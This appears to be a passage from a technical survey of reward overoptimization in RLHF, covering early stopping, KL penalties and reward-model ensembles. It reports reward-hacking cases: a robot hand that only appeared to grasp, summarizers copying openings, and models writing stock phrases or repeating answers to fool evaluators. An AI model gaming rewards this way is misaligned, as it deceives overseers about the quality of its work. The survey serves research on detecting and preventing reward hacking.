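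If the angle is at most θ, true utility never falls before the stopping point. When the proxy's gain per unit of distance declines steadily, the rule also picks the policy on the path with the highest worst-case true utility, where the worst case is taken over all true utilities of a given size within the angle θ of the proxy. If the gain doesn't decline steadily, the rule may stop at a worse point, but true utility still doesn't fall before it. If θ is set too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as full optimization.

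Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, including grids, branching trees and random networks of up to 512 states. In each world, they drew a true reward at random and blended it with another random reward to produce proxies of varying quality. True utility rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases without early stopping, and in none with the rule. They had created both the true reward and the proxy, so they knew the angle between them.

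Stopping early provided this protection but lost a lot of true utility. The next table shows the loss for one of the two optimization methods tested. The other method gave similar results.

| Environment | Mean loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |
| Grid with a safe path | 41% | 36% |
| Plain grid | 29% | 21% |
| Branching tree | 20% | 10% |
| Random network | 10% | 0.1% |

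In most runs, the true reward would not have fallen with further training, so stopping early usually meant ending with less of it. Individual results ranged from a total loss to a 62% gain, and losses tended to be smaller when θ was small. Karwowski and colleagues recommend early stopping mainly for cases where avoiding a fall in true reward is essential.

The angle θ is also hard to estimate for language models. For a model that answers one prompt, each possible text is an action, and η is the list of their probabilities. Projecting a reward onto the polytope then subtracts its average over all texts, so cos θ is the correlation between U and V with every possible text weighted equally. Almost all of those texts are gibberish, so a correlation measured on the reference policy's outputs is weak evidence about θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgments,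 but for a language model the experts would have to grade random strings.

Heavy-tailed error would leave the rule safe but useless, because it would stop training too early. A few very large errors can dominate the proxy reward and push θ towards 90°, where the rule stops at almost any face. A language model starts very close to many faces, since most texts have a probability near zero, so training would end almost immediately.

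### How the stopping signals fail

A KL budget does not detect heavy-tailed error. In the earlier Pareto example, the proxy reward rose by 15 points at a divergence of 0.0003 nats, far below any budget that would allow useful training. Gao and colleagues note more generally that small, well-targeted changes could substantially alter a policy's behavior within a small KL budget.

Held-out measurements can miss the problem too. In catastrophic Goodhart, true utility may stay at the reference policy's level, so a developer who waits for it to fall will never stop. If the extreme outputs are harmful, the test has to include some of them to detect the harm. The policy in the Pareto example produces one extreme output in 100,000 attempts, so a developer would need about 300,000 test outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The extreme outputs' proxy scores would be easier to spot.

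Capping n gives more protection than a KL budget. Best-of-n can return only outputs that appear among its n draws, so it makes any kind of output at most n times as common as under the reference policy. With n = 16, outputs that the reference policy produces once in a trillion attempts stay below 16 in a trillion. By contrast, the Pareto policy makes its extreme outputs ten trillion times as common. But the developer still has to choose n, and the best n varied about a thousandfold in Kwa and colleagues' simulations.

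When error depends on quality, the proxy reward does not show where true utility starts to fall. In the previous section's example, where the reward model was erratic on mediocre outputs, loosening the penalty too far raised the proxy reward and lowered true utility. If the same scores had been exactly right, so that V equaled U, the training run would have had the same outputs, scores and divergences, but true utility would have risen throughout. A stopping rule that uses only these records must stop both runs at the same point, although only the first needs to be stopped.

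Developers therefore need a separate measure of quality, and a second reward model is a common choice. Call its score U₂ = V + X₂. The covariance rule that located the peak of V applies to any score, so with s = 1/β as before,

rate of change of E[U₂] = cov(V, U) + cov(X₂, U)

True utility peaks when cov(V, U) = 0. If the second model's errors still rise with the proxy reward at that point, the second model's score keeps rising and the developer keeps training.

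The following table applies this to the same example. The second model's error on each output is a quarter or a half of the first model's, plus independent noise that averages zero.

| β | Proxy reward | True utility | Held-out score, quarter of error shared | Held-out score, half of error shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 0.67 | 2.64 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 1.59 |
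| 0.5 | 5.78 | −0.60 | 1.00 | 2.59 |

With a quarter of the error shared, the held-out score eventually falls, but by then true utility is well past its peak. With half shared, the held-out score rises in every row of the table. A second model with fully independent errors would track true utility on average, however noisy it was on single outputs. But reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to share errors.

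Human judges can have the same weakness, since the reward model learned from their judgments. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. The same judges would not have discovered the problem by looking at the same camera view again.

### Training recipes without a KL penalty

Many recent recipes for training reasoning models omit the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway. To avoid reward hacking, it also replaces the learned reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. To reduce grading mistakes, the team rewrote mathematics problems so that every answer was an integer.

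DAPO still limits how quickly the policy changes, but not how far it can move in total. For each token, it compares the new probability with the probability under the policy that generated the current batch. Once that ratio rises above 1.28 for a token that training favors, or falls below 0.8 for one that it discourages, the objective gives no further incentive to push the probability in that direction. At 28% growth per batch, a token's probability could rise from one in a million to 23% in 50 batches.

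With these and other changes, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 30% for a baseline method. The published breakdown covers five other changes, so it doesn't show what dropping the KL term contributed. *UloRL* (2025) and *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) follow DAPO in removing the term. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) sets both of its KL coefficients to zero in its main experiments and validates every four training steps.

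Early stopping is still needed when a rule checks the answers. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with DAPO. Its accuracy on the training problems kept improving, but its AIME 2024 score peaked at step 140 and then fell. The reward and the AIME score both measured whether answers were correct, so this was a failure to generalize to new problems, not an error in a reward model.

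Huang and colleagues then restarted training from the best checkpoint, using that checkpoint as the reference policy. They tried four KL coefficients:

- With 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the score improved briefly at best before collapsing.
- With 1.0, it stayed stable but stopped improving.

According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek used the smallest of these values for its R1 reasoning model. Performance deteriorated rapidly when the penalty was instead based on distance from the original base model.

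Huang and colleagues' explanation is that the penalty does little to stop a model from abandoning good solutions. A policy can drop 90% of the reference policy's outputs, by probability, and still have a divergence of only ln 10, or 2.3 nats. They also measured the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π₀ ‖ π), which becomes large when the policy drops outputs that the reference policy would produce. Stronger penalties reduced this divergence much more slowly than the usual one.

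ARMOR adds a correct answer from the reference policy to each group of training samples, which takes about 25% more sampling compute. It also optimizes a mixture of the current and reference policies. With these changes, training could continue for 200 more steps, and the AIME 2024 score rose from 37.1% to 43.0%. Huang and colleagues chose checkpoints by that score, so AIME 2025 is a fairer test, and accuracy on it rose from 15.2% to 18.1%. The peak at step 140 was therefore a limit of the training method, and stopping there would have missed a real improvement.

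Other recent work keeps a KL term but changes how it operates. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) contends that the case for dropping it often applies to base models without supervised fine-tuning. For fine-tuned models, it finds that a penalty keeps training stable and outputs varied. The penalty can overwhelm the reward as training goes on, so the paper's method periodically resets the reference policy. After a reset, the KL term no longer measures the distance from the original model, so a developer can't use it to limit how far the model moves over the whole run. *FG-ExPO* (2026) instead adjusts the penalty to the model's accuracy on each batch, loosening it when accuracy is low and tightening it when accuracy is high.

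Some of the disagreement may come from faulty implementations. Training software estimates the KL term from samples, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that a common way of adding the estimate to the loss biases the model's updates. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model with β = 0.1, the correct versions always performed better. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) includes such a correction and also drops poorly rewarded samples when the policy has moved too far from the version that generated them. A faulty estimate probably doesn't explain the ARMOR result, since Huang and colleagues repeated their test with an estimator meant to avoid this bias and saw the same pattern. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) reports that a penalty scaled to how strongly training favors or discourages each token beat a plain KL penalty in all six experiments.

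A KL penalty may still be necessary with a learned reward. In image generation, *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) still penalizes distance from the initial model, and it reports that large, unstable divergence usually accompanies severe reward hacking. KL is therefore a useful but imperfect warning sign in that setting.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes reward hacking in which a model exploited a learned helpfulness reward and got worse at complex reasoning tasks. According to besthub.dev's *How DeepSeek‑R1’s Reinforcement Learning Redefined LLM Reasoning (Nature Cover Story)*, the developers used learned rewards only in the final 400 steps of training to avoid such exploitation. This amounts to a fixed step limit. A drop in scores on reasoning tasks with checkable answers is a useful warning here because the grading doesn't share the reward model's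 errors. But these scores can't reveal a loss of helpfulness that leaves reasoning intact.

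## What averaging reward models can and cannot cancel

In an ensemble of J reward models, member j gives an output the score

U_j = V + X_j

so all members measure the same true utility V, each with its own error X_j. Averaging leaves any error that the members share intact, and the scores alone can't show how large that shared error is.

### Rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules: the mean score, the minimum score, and the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median, and subtracted the standard deviation instead of the variance. Invented scores for four summaries show how the rules differ when λ = 0.5.

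| Members that overrate the summary | True utility | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| One | 0.5 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 4.0 | 1.20 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| Four | 0 | 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2.40 | 3.0 | 0 | 1.68 |
| Five | 0 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.00 |

One large error can make the mean rank a worse summary higher, so Coste and colleagues do not class it as conservative. The median resists a minority of bad scores but not a majority. The minimum avoids overrating a bad summary if at least one member scores it accurately, but a single member that underrates a good summary can cause it to be rejected. None of these rules can correct an error that all five members share.

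Every rule except the mean also depends on each member's zero point, which the training comparisons don't determine. If one member scores everything 10 points lower than the rest, the minimum is always that member's score. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. The mean is still sensitive to scale, because a member with widely spread scores outweighs the others.

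### The attitude to uncertainty behind each rule

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive most of these rules from one formula. They treat the reward r of a given output as uncertain, with a distribution p that the members' scores approximate. An imaginary adversary replaces p with a worse distribution, but pays τ points for each nat of KL divergence between the two. The lowest expected reward that the adversary can achieve, including this payment, is

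pessimistic reward = −τ · log E[exp(−r/τ)], with the expectation over p

If the penalty on divergence is very large, the adversary can't change anything and the formula gives the mean. If the penalty is close to zero, the adversary puts all the probability on the worst case and the formula gives the minimum. For a Gaussian p, the formula gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2τ). Hahami and colleagues suggest setting τ equal to the KL coefficient β to avoid tuning another setting, although they acknowledge that the two serve different purposes.

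The standard-deviation penalty has the same interpretation if the adversary is limited to d nats of KL divergence instead of being penalized for each nat. For a Gaussian, the lowest mean the adversary can reach is √(2d) standard deviations below the original, so subtracting one standard deviation corresponds to a limit of half a nat. The median does not belong to this family because it ignores how far the other scores lie from the middle one.

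The argument for pessimism is that optimization tends to select overrated outputs. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify it. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version with no adversary, and it raises the reward of uncertain outputs instead of lowering it.

The variance penalty is only an approximation when the scores are not Gaussian. For the summary that one member overrates, the exact formula with τ = 1 gives 0.71, while the variance penalty gives 0.22, below every member's score. Once a member's score is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean, raising it further lowers the combined score. Variance estimates from small ensembles are also poor, with a relative error of about 71% for five members. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation as a default, because small samples give even worse estimates of the distribution's finer shape.

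### How many members an ensemble is worth

Suppose that every member's error has variance σ² and that the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The variance of the mean error is the sum of all J² variances and covariances, divided by J². J of these terms are equal to σ², and the other J(J − 1) are equal to ρσ², so

var(mean error) = [J · σ² + J(J − 1) · ρσ²]/J² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J

When ρ is positive, we can think of each error as a shared part with variance ρσ² and an individual part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Adding members shrinks only the individual part. J independent members would leave a variance of σ²/J, so the correlated ensemble is worth

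effective number of members = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ. If the correlations differ between pairs, the formula still holds with ρ as their average.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number, 5 members | Effective number, 20 members | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.57 | 6.90 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.50 | 3.48 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

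At an error correlation of ρ = 0.5, quadrupling the ensemble size adds the equivalent of less than a quarter of an independent member. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this effect in nine language models from seven families as they judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth only 2.18 independent ones, and five of them were worth 1.96. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

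*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports even higher correlations, between 0.70 and 0.95, for language models' errors in rough numerical estimation. At those correlations, averaging an unlimited number of models reduces error variance only as much as averaging 1.05 to 1.43 independent ones.

### What selection does to the remaining error

Variance describes the error on typical outputs, but optimization picks unusual ones. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, therefore bound the error on the output that best-of-n sampling selects. Let Z₁, …, Z_n be the ensemble's mean errors on the n outputs. The bound assumes that the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance v, in the sense that

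E[exp(sZ_i)] ≤ exp(s²v/2), for every s

The exponential of the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials of all n errors. For any s > 0, this gives

E[max Z_i] ≤ (1/s) · log(n · exp(s²v/2)) = (log n)/s + s · v/2

The right side is smallest at s = √(2 · log n / v). The selected output's error can't exceed the largest error, so

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v · log n)

where the overstatement is the selected output's score minus its true utility. The selected output may also be worse than the best of the n, but only if its error is larger by at least the difference in quality. The expected loss of quality from choosing the wrong output is therefore at most twice the same bound.

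The following table uses n = 64, with σ and the standard deviation of V both equal to 1. The last two columns assume that V and the errors are Gaussian and that V is independent of the errors.

| Scoring | v | Bound on overstatement | Expected overstatement | Rise in V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 2.88 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| Five members, ρ = 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.23 | 1.11 | 1.85 |
| Unlimited members, ρ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.04 | 0.96 | 1.91 |
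| Five independent members | 0.2 | 1.29 | 0.43 | 2.14 |

The five correlated members reduce the overstatement by a third but increase the gain in true utility by only 12%. An ensemble can therefore make the score much more accurate without improving the selected outputs much.

An ensemble with m effective members can choose among n^m outputs with the same bound as a single model choosing among n. If the single model chooses among 64 outputs, five members with a correlation of 0.5 can choose among 1,024, and an unlimited number of such members can choose among 4,096. Five independent members can choose among about a billion.

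The bound allows errors to depend on true utility, and Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches in which earlier scores influence later outputs. The extension requires the errors to remain light-tailed and average zero, given the search so far. Reinforcement learning can break this condition by moving the policy towards outputs that the whole ensemble overrates.

### Why disagreement can't reveal shared error

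A developer would like to estimate the shared error from the members' scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. Take any feature h of the outputs that averages zero over the reference policy's outputs. Add h to the true utility and subtract it from every member's error:

U_j = V + X_j = (V + h) + (X_j − h)

Suppose all five members of a reward-model ensemble give long summaries an extra point. Long summaries may really be a point better, or all five members may overrate them by a point. The scores are identical in both cases, so no statistic computed from them, including the disagreement between members, can distinguish the two.

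Disagreement measures only the individual errors. If it is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean, its expected value is

expected disagreement = (1 − ρ)σ² · (J − 1)/J

provided that the members use the same zero point. Adding the variance of the mean error gives exactly σ². For five members with σ = 1, this splits as follows.

| Correlation ρ | Expected disagreement | Variance of the mean error |
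|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

For a given σ, the members agree most when averaging removes the least error. Optimization need not increase their disagreement. If the errors are Gaussian with equal variances and correlations, and V is independent of them, each member's distance from the mean is independent of the mean itself. The expected disagreement is then the same whether the output with the highest mean score is chosen from 64 outputs or 64 million. With five members and ρ = 0.5, shared error accounts for 83% of the error on the selected output, but only half the variance of each member's error.

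Measuring shared error therefore requires an outside measure of quality, such as human ratings or an automatic check of the answer. But noise in that measure can look like shared error. If a rater scores a summary one point too low, every member appears to overrate it by an extra point. Suppose five members have independent errors with variance 1, and the outside measure has independent noise with variance 1. The members' errors then appear to have a correlation of 0.5, and the ensemble appears equivalent to 1.67 independent members instead of 5.

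Afrin and Shihab correct for this with two outside measures. They compute one member's error from the first measure and another's from the second, so that noise in the measures cancels out of the covariance. This works only if the noise in each measure is independent of the noise in the other and of the reward models' errors. Another reward model may not be a suitable outside measure, because any error it shares with the ensemble stays hidden. The method can also need a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab calculate that a useful guarantee for one real task would take about 100,000 pairs of outputs.

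### Where shared error comes from

Reward models trained on the same comparisons learn from the same wrong labels, so even random labeling mistakes become a source of shared error. Coste and colleagues trained every ensemble member on all the data, with identical labels, because training on less made the reward models worse. The members differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and in the order of the data.

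Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, instead trained each ensemble member on a different random half of the comparisons, counted twice. The members therefore share fewer random labeling mistakes, but a bias among the raters remains in every half. They describe an earlier project in which a summarizer learned to copy the opening sentences of articles. The researchers there suspected that raters short of time had preferred copied text because they took copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

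Ensemble members can also share errors because they start from the same pretrained language model. Gleave and Irving suspected this when they found that disagreement between members was only weakly related to error. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give more direct evidence from two reward models that one developer trained on the same preferences, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model ranked variations of "Love" highest, and the Llama-based model ranked variations of "Freedom" highest. The researchers found the same leanings in the original language models, and the leanings persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data.

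Some ensembles save computing power by sharing most of a network and giving each member its own final layers. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of robot simulation, points out that the spread of such members' predictions can't reflect uncertainty that the shared layers don't capture. The study found that the spread of five fully separate networks matched their errors about twice as well, although those networks also had more parameters.

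Building an ensemble's reward models on different language models should dilute each one's particular biases, but it doesn't guarantee independence, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three were worth about 1.2 independent models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear sign that errors in numerical estimates were more strongly correlated within model families than between them. It lists similar training text and the wording of the questions as possible causes of the shared errors. Mistakes in the answer key could also make errors correlate, but removing the suspect questions changed little. These models were forecasting and estimating, not scoring outputs, so the exact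 correlations may not carry over to reward models.

Finally, reward models can extrapolate in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles estimated uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimated it far from the training data. They suggest that optimization moves a language model's outputs into regions where all the members are wrong in the same direction. A correlation measured on the reference policy's outputs may therefore underestimate the correlation on optimized outputs.

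### When the errors are heavy-tailed

Afrin and Shihab warn that their search bound can be far too optimistic if it uses only the variance of heavy-tailed errors. For example, if a single reward model's error has the Pareto tail t^(−3), the largest error among 64 independent outputs is on average 4.5 standard deviations above the mean error, while the bound would be 2.88. Among a million outputs, the average rises to 155 standard deviations and the bound only to 5.3.

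Now give five members independent errors with this same tail. Averaging divides the variance by five, exactly as the formula says. The mean error exceeds a high threshold t when the five errors add up to more than 5t, and this almost always happens because one of them exceeds 5t by itself. The probability is therefore about

5 · (5t)^(−3) = t^(−3)/25

Averaging five reward models makes extreme errors 25 times rarer but leaves the tail exponent unchanged, so the error is still heavy-tailed and a KL penalty still fails. In the earlier example, where outputs scoring above 1,000,000 raise the proxy reward by 15 points, averaging increases the required KL divergence only from 0.00029 to 0.00032 nats.

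The minimum exceeds t only if all five errors do, which has probability (t^(−3))⁵ = t^(−15). The median exceeds t only if at least three errors do, which has probability of about 10 · t^(−9). The table shows roughly how large an error must be before the best penalized policy exploits it, using the earlier condition that the excess must be greater than β · log(1/q).

| Scoring | Probability of an error above t | Exploited above, β = 10 | Exploited above, β = 100 |
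|---|---|---|---|
| One model | t^(−3) | 150 | 2,300 |
| Mean of five | about t^(−3)/25 | 190 | 2,700 |
| Median of five | about 10 · t^(−9) | 540 | 7,800 |
| Minimum of five | t^(−15) | 1,040 | 14,400 |

A tail of t^(−15) is still heavy, so the minimum doesn't restore the guarantee that some finite β is strong enough. But it could help a great deal in practice. An error above 10 occurs once in 1,000 outputs with one model and once in 10^15 with the minimum, so best-of-n sampling and ordinary training are unlikely to find one by chance.

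The exact pessimistic reward has the same exponent as the minimum, because it is never more than τ · log J higher. Subtracting a multiple of the variance gives an exponent of about 17, because five large errors must also lie close together to avoid the penalty. The exponential formula becomes unstable when the scores are heavy-tailed, so Hahami and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the lower quantiles of the scores in that case, for example by averaging only the lowest ones.

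These improvements depend on independence in the extremes, where even a little shared error is enough to undo them. Suppose that for one output in 1,000, chosen at random, all five members make exactly the same Pareto error, and otherwise their errors are independent. The minimum then exceeds t with a probability of about

t^(−3)/1,000 + t^(−15)

The first term is already larger above t = 1.8. At β = 10, the best policy now exploits errors above about 230 instead of 1,040. The variance penalty doesn't help with these outputs either, because the members agree on them perfectly. Yet the correlation between any two members' errors is only 0.001, and the effective number of members is 4.98 out of 5.

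## Experiments with reward-model ensembles

Ensembles usually beat single reward models in experiments, but optimization still exploits the errors their members share. The most favorable results come from simulated preferences, where much of the error is random. Experiments with human preferences show smaller gains, and evaluators from different model families make many of the same mistakes.

### Simulated preferences

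Coste and colleagues reused Gao and colleagues' gold-reward design. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, trained on human preferences, to label pairs of responses that a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model generated for 46,000 instructions. Because human labelers often disagree, they also made a second version of the dataset with 25% of the labels reversed.

The main experiments used ensembles of five proxies, each with 44 million parameters. The team combined the proxies' scores with the mean, the minimum or the variance penalty, then optimized the policy with either best-of-n sampling, up to n = 12,500 (about 8.4 nats), or 3,000 steps of PPO.

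In best-of-n sampling, ensembles finished with gold scores about 30% higher than single reward models when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With wrong labels, averaging the members' scores still led to overoptimization, but taking the minimum or penalizing variance did not. Ensembles probably gained more from noisy data because their members had more individual error to cancel; the members disagreed much more from the start.

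Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, stopped it without noticeably hurting performance. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which also limited real improvement. For PPO, the abstract's claim that these ensemble rules "practically" eliminate overoptimization therefore holds only with some KL penalty.

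Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement between ensemble members during PPO. When the policy optimized the mean reward, the variance between members nearly tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5 times with noisy ones. With the variance penalty and noisy labels, it grew by only about 20%. Optimizing the mean evidently moved the policy towards outputs that only some members overrated, and the penalty discouraged this.

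Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth helped little. Ensembles also helped when the proxy reward models were larger or trained on more data. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a design that needs less compute, a single 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with three output layers. In a similar simulation, it reports less overoptimization than with an ordinary reward model.

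### Human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and varied how much the ensemble members had in common. They pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes, using different random starting weights and a different sample of text for each version. They then fine-tuned each version five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

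This allowed them to build two kinds of five-member ensemble. In one, every member had a different pretraining run. In the other, all members shared a pretraining run and differed only in the fine-tuning seed. The table shows how often a larger T5 reward model preferred the selected output to one from the reference policy. The ensembles in the table use their members' mean score.

| Task | Parameters per reward model | Single model | Different fine-tuning only | Different pretraining |
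|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant replies, best of 32 | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant replies, best of 32 | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant replies, best of 32 | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

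Varying the pretraining of the reward models helped in every row of the table. Varying only the fine-tuning produced about 40% as much gain on summaries and 50% to 70% as much on assistant replies.

An ensemble is not clearly a better use of parameters than a single larger reward model. Five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining, 3.85 billion parameters in total, matched one 3-billion-parameter model on summaries (85.0% against 85.3%) and beat it on assistant replies (79.2% against 77.9%). But five of the smallest models, with 1.1 billion parameters in total, did worse than a single 770-million-parameter model on both tasks.

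The experiment also shows how much error reward models share through pretraining. When one 3-billion-parameter model chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choices an average of 2.21 points higher than a random summary. Models with the same pretraining scored them 1.96 points higher, and models with different pretraining only 1.68 points higher. If 1.68 is taken as the true gain, the first model overstated it by 0.53 points, and models with the same pretraining detected less than half of that error. At the two smaller sizes, they detected under 30%. These figures probably understate the error, because all 25 models had learned from the same human comparisons.

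Reinforcement learning optimized more strongly against the ensembles. The next table gives the larger T5 model's scores for summarizers trained against 770-million-parameter reward models, again with the mean rule.

| KL coefficient β | Single model | Different fine-tuning only | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |

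Only the ensemble with different pretraining kept improving at the weakest penalty. Even that ensemble overoptimized when its members had 220 million parameters, and its score fell from −0.34 to −0.82 between the last two settings. None of the three declined over this range when the members had 3 billion parameters.

The evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it may have missed some of the damage. Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on those comparisons, to repeat the evaluation for the largest reward models. PaLM 2's judgments also favored ensembles, but they showed more overoptimization during reinforcement learning than the first evaluator's did.

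### Errors that every member made

The team then looked for changes in the outputs that the scores might hide. They found several that ensembles did not prevent, even with different pretraining:

- Assistants trained with reinforcement learning wrote about half of their answers as lists. Only about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and a measure of copying from the original post doubled too.
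- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

The lists are the most surprising case, because they appeared equally often in the preferred and rejected responses in the preference data. Preferred summaries were slightly longer and copied slightly more, and optimization exaggerated both tendencies. For news summaries, ensembles brought little benefit of any kind. The team suspects that every reward model rewarded the same easy strategy of writing less, since a short summary has fewer chances to be wrong.

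Even a small shared bias can have this effect. Under the best penalized policy, a bonus of Δ points for lists multiplies their odds by exp(Δ/β). The assistants in this comparison used β = 0.05. If they initially wrote lists 8% of the time, as in the preference data, a bonus of only 0.12 points would raise the share to 50%. Averaging would have to remove almost all the bias to prevent this increase.

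### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Both studies found that ensembles beat single reward models and that a KL penalty helps further, but they disagree on whether ensembles can eliminate overoptimization. Differences in the variety of ensemble members don't explain the disagreement, because Coste and colleagues got the better results with members that shared their pretraining, the kind of ensemble that did worse in Eisenstein's experiments.

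The labels are a more likely explanation. In the simulation, the gold model defines true utility and also labels the data, so the only mistakes in the labels are the reversals the researchers added. Those reversals aren't consistently related to length or format, whereas human labelers tend to prefer certain lengths and formats, and every ensemble member learns those preferences from the labels.

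The studies also measured failure differently. If the simulation's gold model scores lists too highly, answers with more lists count as better. Eisenstein and colleagues found their clearest failures by examining the outputs directly, which doesn't depend on an evaluator's scores.

Eisenstein and colleagues also suggest that the simulation by Coste and colleagues may have optimized less thoroughly. It recorded the policy's score and divergence at successive points in a training run, but another policy with the same divergence might have had a higher proxy reward. Eisenstein and colleagues instead trained a separate policy to rough convergence for each KL coefficient.

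The gains are hard to compare because a percentage change in a reward score depends on where the scale's zero is set. In Eisenstein's results for 3-billion-parameter reward models, using ensemble members with different pretraining raised the evaluator's average score by 42%, from 0.585 to 0.831, but raised the win rate by less than five percentage points.

The conflicting results on how to combine scores are easier to reconcile. Conservative rules beat the mean in the noisy simulation, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues found the mean at or near the top in most comparisons. But on Reddit summaries, their conservative rules did slightly better with the smallest reward models. Penalizing disagreement among reward models seems to help most when individual errors are large, as they are likely to be in a 44-million-parameter model with a quarter of its labels reversed.

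### Evaluators from different families

More recent experiments combine language models from different developers, which should have less in common than five versions of T5. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics problems without giving it the answers. The reward for each solution was the log of the probability that an evaluator assigned to "Yes" when given the question "Is the answer correct?"

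When the model evaluated its own answers, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the accuracy from training on the correct answers. With much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to write stock phrases presenting its answer as the only logical conclusion, or to repeat the answer many times.

The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the Qwen model itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The model had learned styles of reasoning to which most of the evaluators gave high rewards even when the answer was wrong.

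Averaging logarithms is a fairly strict way to combine evaluators. If three give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the average reward is −1.16, the same as if all four had given it about 31%. A wrong solution could therefore score near the maximum only if no evaluator gave "Yes" a very low probability. The maximum is zero, since a probability can't exceed 1, so the collapse did not require enormous rewards. The collapse fits shared error on poor outputs better than heavy-tailed error. The training objective had no KL term, so the experiment doesn't show whether a KL penalty would have helped.

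Rentschler and Roberts found that showing a single evaluator the correct answers to a small fraction of the training problems worked much better than adding evaluators. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator saw answers to 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it saw answers to 1%.

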